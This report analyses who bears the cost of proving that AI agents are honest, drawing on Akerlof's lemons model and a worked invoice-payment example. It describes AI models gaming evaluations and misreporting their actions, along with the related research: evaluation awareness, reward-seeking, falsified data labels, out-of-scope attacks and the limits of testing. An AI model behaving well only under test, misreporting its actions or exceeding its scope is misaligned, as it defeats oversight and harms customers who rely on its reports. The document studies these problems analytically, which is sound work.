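# Who pays to prove that an AI system is not deceptive

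## What has to be proved, and what the proof costs

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that acts for its user, for example by logging in to websites, filling in forms, placing orders and moving money. Some agents may behave well only when someone is checking. Buyers, regulators and the public can't easily tell these agents from ones that always behave well. The makers and users of well-behaved agents therefore pay for audits and certificates, and accept restrictions, that they would not need if the other kind did not exist. In the 1970s, economists explained how such costs arise in the markets for used cars, jobs and insurance. AI differs from those markets because the product itself may hide how it behaves.

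Suppose a firm wants to use an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent would read each invoice, match it to an order and send the money. Its vendor promises that the agent pays only what the firm owes and that its log lists everything it did. Even if the promise is true, the vendor still has to prove it. A demonstration shows only how the agent behaves during demonstrations. The log is weak evidence on its own, because the agent writes it. A month of correctly handled test invoices is better evidence, but a deceptive agent that could recognise the test would handle them correctly too.

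Firms are already testing something close to this. In October 2026, Visa, the payments company BILL and the billing company Billtrust announced a pilot in which BILL's agent pays business invoices without a person authenticating the payment (Business Standard, *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments*, 2026). The agent carries a digital stand-in for the customer's payment details and instructions on what to pay and how. The pilot covers invoices that the buyer has already approved (Bramwell, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, 2026). Billtrust verifies the agent before admitting it to a supplier's portal (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals*, 2026).

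PYMNTS also reports a survey of 2,474 small and mid-size businesses about AI tools supplied by their financial institutions. Tools that keep track of spending and bills appealed to 31% of them, and tools that make the payments appealed to 21%. Either distrust or satisfaction with how they pay bills now could explain the gap, and we can't tell which from these percentages.

In this report, an AI system is honest if its behaviour and reports when observed match what it does when unobserved. It is deceptive if it behaves or reports well when observed in order to hide different behaviour or aims. An honest payment agent can still be slow and make mistakes, provided that its reports show them. An agent whose behaviour drifts between the trial and daily use, with no aim of hiding anything, is unreliable but not deceptive. Nobody can derive an agent's honesty like a theorem, so "proof" here means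 evidence strong enough for a buyer or a regulator to act on.

### Three hidden facts

People who worry about being cheated by an AI product often mean different things. The model may be less able than advertised, the developer may misstate what it knows about the model, or the model may hide its own conduct, possibly from its developer as well. The subject here is concealment by the model. The other two are the most similar problems for which data exist.

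Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, describes a case of overstated ability. A planning agent reviewing a contract finds another agent in a public registry and asks it to summarise the indemnification clauses. The second agent runs on a smaller, cheaper model that writes fluent legal prose but does not reliably track which party indemnifies which. It returns a tidy but incorrect summary, and nothing in the exchange reveals the error.

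In Mittal's notation, agent *i* has a true reliability *rᵢ*, the probability that its result is correct, and an advertised capability *aᵢ*. The caller sees only *aᵢ*. In the main protocols agents now use to find and call one another, *aᵢ* effectively only records whether the registry lists the skill. Errors also compound when agents work in a chain. If three agents are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right about 61% of the time (0.85³).

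Mittal calls the failure in that story "confident-wrong" and treats it as non-adversarial, because the agent sincerely reports a mistaken belief. This makes it comparatively easy to test for. The caller can slip in a task whose answer it already knows, and an agent that can't do the work will tend to fail even if it recognises the test, whereas a deceptive agent has the skill to pass. Mittal's paper is an analysis without new measurements, but *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) examined the same hidden fact in an experiment. It put people in a simulated market where some AI systems were accurate and others were not, and varied how much the buyers could learn about each.

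Misstatement by the developer is a different problem. The payment agent's vendor might have internal results showing that the agent sometimes pays an invoice twice, and leave them out of the brochure. The model could be perfectly transparent while the company hides the problem, and the company's documents would expose it. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which language models play the better-informed party. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), five models bargained while holding private information, and all five scored on the dishonest side of the scale's neutral midpoint. One judge model rated them as rarely lying outright and mostly misleading or withholding information, while a second judge model marked more statements as outright lies. The uninformed agents were, if anything, too trusting.

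*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) found the opposite pattern of trust in a market for credence goods, which are services such as repairs where the expert knows better than the customer what the customer needs. When language models played both roles and customers could verify which treatment they had received, no customer ever approached an expert. Avoiding most experts was sensible, because they had set prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable. But one type of expert charged equal markups, which left it no reason to undertreat anyone, and it got no customers either. In this small example, an honest party lost business because others were dishonest. However, this was a simulation with language models on both sides, whereas real developers have lawyers, reputations and repeat customers.

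Now suppose that the payment agent itself approves a padded invoice and records in its log that the amounts matched. Or suppose that it performed well in the trial month because it detected that it was being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The vendor may not know about either. If questioned, it would then sincerely give a false answer, and a subpoena for its files would turn up nothing. Most economic theory of hidden quality assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell, but the seller of a deceptive model may know little more than the buyer.

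OpenAI dropped its planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the tests found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done. OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorised scope and one of reporting its actions, according to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026).

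A model can misreport its actions by mistake, without trying to cover anything up. In this case, the tests caught the misreporting. A model that misreported its actions only outside the tests would have gone on sale, and there would have been no news story about it.

### The parties and their costs

Six parties have a stake in the payment agent. The model is the trained network that makes the agent's decisions, and the developer is the company that trained it. The deployer builds the model into a product and sells it. The developer and deployer can be the same company, and "vendor" means whichever of them signs the contract. The customer is the firm whose money the agent moves. The auditor is an outside examiner. The public is everyone else the agent's actions affect, starting with the suppliers waiting to be paid.

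The verification burden is everything these parties spend or lose to show that a system is honest: fees, staff, delay, disclosure, wrongful rejection and forgone use. Most of it falls under audit, attestation or capability restriction.

An audit is an examination of a system and its developer's claims by an outside party with access to non-public evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols provide for a secure on-site environment, agreed scopes, dispute resolution, conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and a disclosure period around publication. Staffing these arrangements costs money on top of the auditor's fees, and some of them take time whatever the auditor charges.

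Attestation is a signed or cryptographic statement that a stated model, test or computation was the one used. It addresses Mittal's concern that a provider can swap the model behind an unchanged advertisement. Mittal proposes a signed transcript of a public benchmark that anyone can re-run, so that one careful evaluation serves many callers. Payment companies have started with verifying identity, which does not establish how an agent will behave. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help merchants verify agents and keep out malicious bots.

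A capability restriction is any limit placed on a system's release, permissions or autonomy because its honesty is unproved. *AI Agent Completes B2B Supplier Payment in Visa and LianLian Trial* (Grant, 2026) describes an agent that compared suppliers, placed an order and paid for it within spending and approval limits. If the agent is honest, its owner loses something whenever a good purchase falls outside those limits. Not all of that loss comes from the possibility of deception, because spending limits also limit the damage from ordinary mistakes, and firms set them for human staff too. The most extreme restriction is withholding a model altogether, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

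Any of these measures can produce a false rejection, in which an honest system fails a test or others treat it as deceptive. False rejections are hard to count because a firm that turns away an honest agent never finds out what the agent would have done.

### Burden of proof, invoice and incidence

"Who pays?" is partly a question about the burden of proof, which determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if there is none. If the burden is on the vendor, an agent isn't deployed until the vendor has shown that it is not deceptive. If the burden is on the customer or a regulator, the agent is deployed until someone shows that it is deceptive, and the people it might harm in the meantime bear the risk.

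Official opinion in the United States has leaned towards putting the burden of proof on the makers of AI systems. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, the federal agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, holds that those who release AI systems should prove that the systems perform as claimed and keep proving it for as long as the systems are in use. At least one developer, OpenAI, accepts a version of this for its own work. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

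The party with the burden of proof need not be the one that pays the auditor. A government could demand evidence from a developer and fund the testing itself. Whoever pays the auditor may also pass the cost on. Economists use the term "incidence" for who bears a cost in the end, once prices and purchases have adjusted. NTIA reports a concern that mandatory certification or licensing before release could favour incumbents. This is a concern about incidence, because a large company can spread a fixed cost over many sales and a start-up cannot, so the same rule and the same fee can burden the start-up much more.

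### Terms from the economics of hidden information

Adverse selection occurs when one side of a deal knows more about quality than the other, and the terms on offer attract bad participants more than good ones. George Akerlof showed in 1970 that severe adverse selection produces a lemons market, in which buyers cannot see quality, so they pay a price based on average quality and good sellers leave.

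A signal is an action the informed side takes to reveal its type, such as a vendor's promise to refund any misdirected payment. It is informative only if sending it is less worthwhile for the bad type than for the good type.

In screening, the uninformed side sets a test or offers a choice of contracts to get the other side to reveal its type. The customer might plant false invoices in the agent's inbox, or offer vendors a choice between a flat fee now and a larger one after a year of clean accounts.

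In a pooling equilibrium, honest and deceptive vendors look alike, and no one gains by changing strategy. Buyers then have to treat every vendor as an average vendor.

In a separating equilibrium, the types act differently enough for buyers to tell them apart, and neither type gains by copying the other. According to Mittal, when agents overstate their ability, the types can separate if the cost of keeping up the claim through tests and repeated dealings, *c*, exceeds the gain from overclaiming, *g*.

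These definitions fit overstated ability and misstatement by the developer fairly well. They fit concealment by the model less well, because the informed party is then the model, which signs no contracts and pays no fees. The developer knows only how it trained the model and how hard it searched for problems, so its signals can convey at most a probability that the model is honest.

### A worked example

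In this example, one contract for the payment agent is worth $100 to the buyer if the agent is honest and costs the buyer $400 if it is deceptive, before counting the contract's price. Serving the contract costs an honest vendor $80 and a deceptive one $60, and 5% of vendors offer deceptive agents. All five numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Honest agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
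| Share of vendors | 95% | 5% |
| Worth to the buyer, before the price | $100 | −$400 |
| Vendor's cost of serving the contract | $80 | $60 |

A "deceptive vendor" here is one whose agent is deceptive, whether or not the vendor knows it. One can read the $20 difference in cost as the training and monitoring that only the honest vendor pays for. If both vendors charge the same price, the deceptive vendor earns $20 more per contract.

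A contract with an honest vendor creates $20 of value, the $100 benefit minus the $80 cost. A false rejection loses that $20. Accepting a deceptive agent costs the buyer $400 plus the price, so a buyer will tolerate many false rejections to avoid accepting one deceptive agent.

The same $20 is also the most that an honest contract can bear in verification costs. If buyers could see honesty for free and the price settled at $90, the buyer and the honest vendor would gain $10 each. If revealing honesty instead requires a $10 audit per contract, which the vendor pays for, and the price rises to $96, the buyer's gain falls to $4 and the vendor's to $6. The buyer then bears $6 of the audit's cost, even though the vendor paid the auditor. If the audit costs $25, no price works for both sides, since the vendor would need at least $105 and the buyer would pay at most $100. Without the audit, the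 honest vendor loses the sale, and the two sides lose the $20 gain even though neither has paid an auditor.

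## Why good behaviour under test does not settle the matter

The $10 audit in the last example was always right. Real tests fail some honest agents and pass some deceptive ones, and the value of a pass depends on how often each happens. Suppose there are 1,000 vendors in the same proportions as before, with 950 offering honest payment agents and 50 offering deceptive ones. A buyer sends every agent a month of test invoices. Honest agents sometimes misread an invoice, so they pass 90% of the time. Deceptive agents pass 20% of the time.

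| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Deceptive agents | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| All agents | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

Only 10 of the 865 agents that pass are deceptive, or 1.2%, compared with 5% before the test. But 95 of the 135 that fail are honest, or 70%. Each honest agent is unlikely to fail, but there are so many of them that they make up most of the failures. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a pass multiplies the odds that an agent is honest by the ratio of the honest pass rate to the deceptive pass rate, 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. This raises the odds from 19:1 to 85.5:1.

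If the deceptive agents recognise the test and behave for a month exactly as honest agents would, they also pass 90% of the time. Of the 900 agents that pass, 45 are deceptive. That is 5%, the same share as before the test. The multiplier is 1, so the fee was wasted, and 95 honest vendors still lost a contract.

A second month of testing doesn't help if deceptive agents can recognise the test. Assuming the two months' results are independent, both honest and deceptive agents pass both months 81% of the time. The deceptive share of the agents that pass stays at 5%, and the number of honest agents the buyer rejects rises from 95 to about 180. If deceptive agents could not recognise the test, only 2 of the 50 would pass both months.

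Much depends on how often deceptive agents pass the tests. Nobody can measure that rate in a real market without already knowing which agents are deceptive, but researchers can measure how well models distinguish tests from real use.

### How well models recognise tests

Researchers usually measure whether a model can recognise a test by showing it a transcript and asking whether it came from a test or from real use. They score the answers by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. In 2025 Needham and colleagues tried this with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

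Li and colleagues built a newer benchmark, with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and ran 12 models on it. For each model, they picked the questions that best brought out its ability, up to five from a pool of 20. Scores ran from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest. All three companies have released stronger models since, so 0.89 probably understates what the best models can do now.

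These scores could be too high or too low. A model that can spot a test when asked may not consider the question otherwise, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted. But the method assumes that models answer honestly. A deceptive model would have a reason to feign ignorance, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested for this. The scores also depend on the choice of transcripts. The identity of the model that produced a real-use transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed, enough to change the ranking of the models.

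Another measure is how often a model remarks, unprompted, on the test in its written reasoning. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 did this significantly more often than its earlier models. When Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it found low rates of deception but could not rule out that the rates were low partly because the model was aware of the tests, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025).

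The clearest case so far is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Apollo had three days to test a near-final version. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100, a rate about two hundred times higher. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's figure rose to 50.6% when it had the most time to think. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model.

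A model can notice that it is being tested without being deceptive. But a deceptive model that also noticed could have produced the same results as Astra, so even if Astra is honest, its good behaviour earned it almost no credit.

Awareness of being tested can also make an honest system look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges and checked whether it attacked targets outside the assignment. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra's reasoning often included the correct suggestion that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly identifies a simulation, these failures exaggerate the danger. However, the institute notes that other developers' models have described parts of a real environment as simulated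 just before overstepping their instructions, so a customer can't simply excuse the failures.

One remedy is to make the test look like real use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation as it was, and had Astra produce the next turn while another model imitated the software tools. A judge model trying to identify the original records picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, far less than in Apollo's tests but more than the 0.76% in the original traffic.

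In this exercise, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The gap was about as large when OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. This is better evidence than Apollo's low rates, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Producing such evidence also requires a large store of real interactions, which developers have but most of their customers don't.

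An OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* is much more pessimistic. It argues that models are becoming so aware of their circumstances that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave if humans could no longer constrain them. The replayed conversations suggest that this claim is too strong for coding tasks. But the statement is mainly about a model that finds it can overpower its overseers, and OpenAI has no past conversations with a model in that position to replay.

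### Training a model to please its grader

A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if the model would behave differently outside one. That depends partly on its training. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores the model's outputs, and these scores determine the rewards. The model could learn from this to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking.

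The two tendencies produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents about what its grader and OpenAI's leadership each want. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the leadership demands honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The team avoided putting these claims in a prompt because a capable model may suspect a test and act on what it thinks the tester wants.

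Researchers tested an early and a late checkpoint, or saved copy, from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Both copies faced a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can't finish the work without it.

| How often the model broke its promise | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
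| Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, much more than the early checkpoint's did. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

The team also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, and tracked them over four checkpoints and 14 coding evaluations. On average, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law changed little. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), examines four evaluations most closely. Two of them showed a clear rise in siding with the grader, and two gave mixed results.

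Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please one party. It usually identified the right party, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. They also tried it on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on its tasks for reward. That version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

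This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on who is grading. It doesn't show that any product on sale behaves this way, since the o3 checkpoints had no safety training and the researchers had planted the beliefs. A reward-seeking model need not be deceptive in the strict sense, because it may have nothing to hide. But the buyer of a payment agent has much the same problem with either kind of model, because good behaviour in the trial month may not last.

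### What no test can prove

Two theoretical papers argue that no test, however good, can completely settle whether an AI system is deceptive, but both depend on assumptions that are worth checking.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, illustrates the problem with programs that cross a grid containing a bridge and deadly lava. Guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One program always avoids the lava. Another relies on the guardrails and makes mistakes without them. A third takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps. All three can pass every test. The second program is unreliable, while the third uses the guardrails to decide which standard to apply.

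The theorem generalises this. It assumes that the tester sees behaviour in only a limited set of situations, that a model can respond to cues that accompany testing, and that two possible dispositions would produce the same behaviour in the tested situations but different behaviour elsewhere. Both dispositions would then give the tester the same data, so no rule for interpreting the data can distinguish them.

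The conclusion follows almost immediately from the last assumption, that two such dispositions exist, and it would follow even if models could not recognise tests. The same reasoning applies to a job applicant on a trial shift, yet employers still learn something from trial shifts because they have some idea of how people who do well on them tend to behave later. The theorem does not establish how often training produces a model that behaves well only in tests. Santos-Grueiro says that it is not a universal impossibility result, and shows that such a model can exist by training a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt makes the evaluation explicit and to behave differently when it doesn't. That took deliberate effort, so we learn little from it about ordinary training. The o3 results are more informative on this point.

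A further result in the paper is more useful to someone designing a test. Let *I* be the amount of information that the model's surroundings give it about whether it is in a test, and let *V* be the largest possible difference in the probability of any action between tests and real use. Then

*V* ≤ √(2*I*).

If tests and real use are equally common, a model that can always tell them apart has *I* ≈ 0.69 nats. To guarantee that behaviour differs by at most 10 percentage points, the tester must reduce *I* to 0.005, and for 1 percentage point, to 0.00005. More realistic tests leave less room for deception, but they have to be almost indistinguishable from real use before this formula guarantees much.

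In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that a certification procedure can have any two of three properties but not all three. The procedure is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, and complete if it never rejects an aligned one. It is tractable if it runs in a reasonable time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

Checking that a neural network has a given property on every input is NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can do it quickly for all networks. For systems that can carry out any computation, no method can always answer the question, even with unlimited time. Agarwal acknowledges that today's language models are not such systems because their memory and precision are limited, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them. That result describes the worst case, and some networks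 may be easy to check.

The rest of the argument concerns sampling. Agarwal uses a toy system that answers "1" to any number above some threshold between 0 and 1, and counts it as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values. Suppose a tester tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Every aligned system gives the same answers as the system with a threshold of 0.06, so a tester who must never certify a bad system has to reject them all.

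In the toy example, a single question at 0.05 would separate the two systems, but with a payment agent nobody knows which invoice would expose it. The proof assumes that the verdict depends only on the system's answers. A tester who can analyse the network itself is limited only by computation. In Agarwal's demonstration, a tool proved a safety property of a tiny network across 49% of a region containing infinitely many inputs, but could not reach a verdict at 64% and above.

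A practical certifier therefore has to give up some speed, coverage or certainty. Exact but slow verification can work for small components. A certifier can also avoid false approvals by covering fewer situations, such as only invoices below $5,000 from existing suppliers. Most current tests of AI systems instead leave some chance of approving a bad one.

Statistics can usually put an upper limit on the chance that an agent that passed its tests will commit a violation in use. If an agent handles 3,000 randomly chosen invoices without a violation, the buyer can be 95% confident that it commits violations on fewer than about 0.1% of such invoices. This calculation is not valid if the agent can tell which invoices are in the sample.

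### What the test buys

A buyer doesn't need to be certain that an agent is honest. In the worked example, if a share *p* of the available agents is deceptive, a contract is worth 100 − 500*p* dollars to the buyer on average. An honest vendor needs at least $80, so the two can agree on a price if *p* is at most 4%, leaving aside the cost of testing. A test that deceptive agents can't recognise brings *p* down to 1.2%, below that limit.

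Developers also express their confidence in degrees. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

The same test gives less confidence as deceptive agents get better at passing it. Suppose each test costs $10 and each false rejection loses the $20 of value an honest contract would have created. The 950 honest vendors pay $9,500 in fees, and falsely rejecting 95 of them loses another $1,900. That $11,400 total stays the same however well the deceptive agents do.

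| Deceptive agents that pass | Deceptive share of agents that pass | Cost to honest vendors and their customers per percentage point removed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | about $3,000 |
| 50% | 2.8% | about $5,300 |
| 80% | 4.5% | about $21,500 |
| 90% | 5.0% | no reduction |

When deceptive agents pass the test 80% of the time, they make up more than 4% of the agents that pass. An honest vendor can therefore pay for the test, pass it, and still find no buyer willing to pay $80.

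The buyer might adopt a stricter rule, such as rejecting any agent whose reasoning mentions a test. If 40% of the 950 honest agents mentioned one, close to the rate Apollo found in Astra's samples, the rule would reject 380 of them before anyone had graded an invoice. A deceptive agent could get past the rule by not mentioning the test.

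## How hidden deception can drive honest sellers out of a market

Buyers who can't tell honest agents from deceptive ones have to offer every vendor the same price. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) showed that such a price can drive sellers of better-than-average goods out of the market. The article earned Akerlof a share of a Nobel prize, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) described it as "probably the single most important contribution" to the economics of information.

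### Akerlof's used cars

Akerlof begins by explaining why a car loses much of its value as soon as it leaves the showroom. Some new cars are good and some are lemons, and at first nobody knows which. After a few months the owner has a fair idea but a buyer doesn't, so good and bad used cars sell for the same price. That price must be lower than the price of a new car, or the owner of a lemon could sell it, buy a new car and get another chance at a good one. The owner of a good car therefore can't sell it for what it is worth, or even for what an average new car is worth. Many of these owners keep their cars, so most of the used cars on sale are lemons.

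With more than two grades of quality, the market can disappear. In Akerlof's model, quality *x* ranges evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a potential buyer, so both sides could gain from the sale of every car. Owners know their own cars' quality, but buyers know only the average quality of cars on sale at a given price.

At any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars have a quality of *p* or less will sell, so the average quality on sale is *p*/2. Buyers value the average car at 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. Buyers therefore refuse at every price, and nobody trades.

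The market would collapse in rounds. If every owner offered a car, average quality would be 1 and buyers would pay up to 1.5. Owners of cars better than 1.5 would then withdraw, lowering the average to 0.75 and the most buyers would pay to about 1.13. More owners would withdraw, and each round would take another quarter off the price. *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (2026) uses rounds like these to study other markets. Two markets with the same average quality can deteriorate at different speeds and stop at different levels, depending on how widely quality varies.

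The market collapses because owners know more about their cars than buyers do, not just because some cars are bad. If the owners were as ignorant as the buyers, an average car would be worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer, and every car could be sold at a price in between. Akerlof counts the lost trade as a cost of dishonesty. Besides the money that cheated buyers lose, society bears "the loss incurred from driving legitimate business out of existence".

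### The same calculation for payment agents

In the worked example, 5% of vendors offer deceptive agents, so a buyer who cares only about the average result will pay at most

0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × $400 = $75.

That is less than the honest vendor's $80 cost, so the honest vendor leaves. Only deceptive agents remain, and no buyer wants one at any price, so trade stops.

Each extra percentage point of deception lowers the most the buyer will pay by $5. On average, the buyer loses $1 per contract because one fewer in a hundred delivers its $100, and another $4 because one more does $400 of damage.

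| Deceptive share of vendors | Most a buyer will pay | Honest vendor's profit at that price |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $20 |
| 2% | $90 | $10 |
| 4% | $80 | $0 |
| 5% | $75 | −$5, so it leaves |

Other vendors' deception reduces what honest vendors can earn well before it drives them out. At a deceptive share of 2%, the most they can earn has already fallen by half. They leave at 4%, which is the $20 gain from an honest contract divided by the $500 difference between what an honest and a deceptive agent are worth to the buyer. Thin margins and large losses therefore lower the share of deception a market can withstand. If a deceptive agent cost the buyer only $100, the difference would be $200, and honest vendors could stay until the deceptive share reached 10%.

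The honest vendors all leave together because they have the same costs. Suppose instead that half of the 950 honest vendors could serve the contract for $70. They could still profit at a price of $75. But once the other 475 had left, the deceptive share would rise from 5% to 9.5%. Buyers would then pay at most about $52, so the lower-cost vendors would have to leave too.

Even a lemon in Akerlof's market is worth more to its buyer than to its seller, so his traders would gain on average if they exchanged every car without knowing its quality. A deceptive payment agent, unlike a lemon, destroys $460 of value (the buyer's $400 loss plus the vendor's $60 cost). If 1,000 vendors each served one contract, the 950 honest ones would create $19,000 and the 50 deceptive ones would destroy $23,000. Buyers are therefore right to refuse to buy, but they lose the $19,000 they could have shared with honest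 vendors if they had been able to identify them.

This affects which remedies make sense. Akerlof used the lemons model to argue for Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Each older person might be willing to pay the expected cost of cover, but no insurer can sell it because any price attracts too many people who expect to be ill. A public scheme that covers everyone solves that problem. But a scheme that made every firm buy a payment agent would lose money as long as 5% of the agents were deceptive.

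### When developers choose the quality

AI developers decide how much to spend on making a model reliable or honest, whereas the car owners in Akerlof's model do not choose the quality of their cars. *Endogenous Lemon Markets* finds that the damage to trade can be dire when the distribution of quality is not fixed in advance. Mittal analyses a version of this problem for networks in which AI agents hire one another.

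In Mittal's model, a share λ of providers are reliable and succeed with probability *r*<sub>H</sub>. The rest succeed with a lower probability, *r*<sub>L</sub>. The more reliable callers believe a provider is, the more they pay it or the more work they send it. Any provider can advertise anything for free, and nobody checks its claims.

By Mittal's Theorem 1, callers then learn nothing from the advertisements. If one advertisement made callers expect more reliability than another, every provider using the weaker one could switch at no cost and earn more, so the weaker one would disappear. In the resulting pooling equilibrium, callers expect the average reliability, λ*r*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − λ)*r*<sub>L</sub>, from every provider, and all providers earn the same.

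The theorem depends on every provider wanting to make the best possible claim. Kim (2008), in *Cheap Talk in the Decentralized Market for Lemons*, shows that free claims can be informative when they sort buyers and sellers into segments. This requires a modest claim to have some advantage, such as a quicker sale, though at a lower price. That could hold for reliability, since an agent that is right 55% of the time may be worth a little money. It is much less plausible for honesty, because a deceptive payment agent is not worth having at any price.

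Corollary 1.1 adds an earlier stage in which a provider can pay to become reliable. Callers can't see whether it did, so paying lowers its profit without raising its revenue. No provider pays, and reliability across the network falls to *r*<sub>L</sub>, even if no provider leaves.

Under Proposition 1.2, reliable providers stay in the market if the average price is at least what they could earn elsewhere. Otherwise they leave, callers learn to expect *r*<sub>L</sub>, and unreliable providers stay if the lower price is still acceptable to them. A market in mediocre contract summaries might survive at a low price, but payment agents are the extreme case, because a buyer would have to be paid $400 to accept a deceptive one.

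Mittal also simulated the collapse. Half of the providers had invested in reliability at the start. Reliable providers succeeded 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%. When advertisements were unverified, almost no providers were still investing after a few rounds, and average reliability fell to 55%. A chain of five such agents gives a correct final answer about 5% of the time. The results are averages over 24 runs, but Mittal chose the success rates and used no language model, so the simulation illustrates the proofs and is not evidence about real agents.

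The bad agents in this model are unreliable rather than scheming. The investment result carries over to honesty fairly easily, because it only requires that buyers can't see who invested. The exit result is harder to transfer because Mittal's formal model assumes that each provider knows its own type, while elsewhere the paper describes overclaiming as sincerely reporting a mistaken belief. Theorem 1 holds either way, since a provider that didn't know its type would still choose the strongest advertisement. But it is less clear why good providers would leave if they didn't know they were good.

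### When the seller doesn't know either

The developer of a deceptive model may be as unaware of the deception as its customers. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer in this position. In the opening example, the designer knows that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. The designer gives an AI an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60% and asks which patients benefit. In the best case, an aligned AI correctly reports that the smaller group contains everyone who benefits. A misaligned AI with the same knowledge could report that the treatment works for two-thirds of the larger group and nobody in the smaller one. That also averages to 40%, so the designer's records don't expose the lie, and the designer treats only the larger group, where nobody benefits.

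Here the informed party is the AI, which will not withdraw from the market however low the price falls. The designer in this model responds by limiting what the AI can see, so distrust makes the AI less useful but drives no one out of the market.

If vendors know nothing about their own agents, Akerlof's case of equal ignorance applies. Suppose every vendor has a cost of $70 and 5% of the agents are deceptive, but nobody knows which. Buyers still pay up to $75, which now covers every vendor's cost. The honest vendors have no special reason to leave, so the deceptive share stays at 5% and trade continues, although some buyers will lose $400.

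The original example is different because the honest vendor's costs are higher. A vendor that doesn't know whether its model is honest still knows that it spent an extra $20 on training and monitoring, and it will leave if the price doesn't cover that. If careful vendors tend to have more honest models, their departure makes the remaining agents worse on average, and the lemons process continues. How far the lemons result applies to deceptive AI therefore depends on how much this spending improves honesty.

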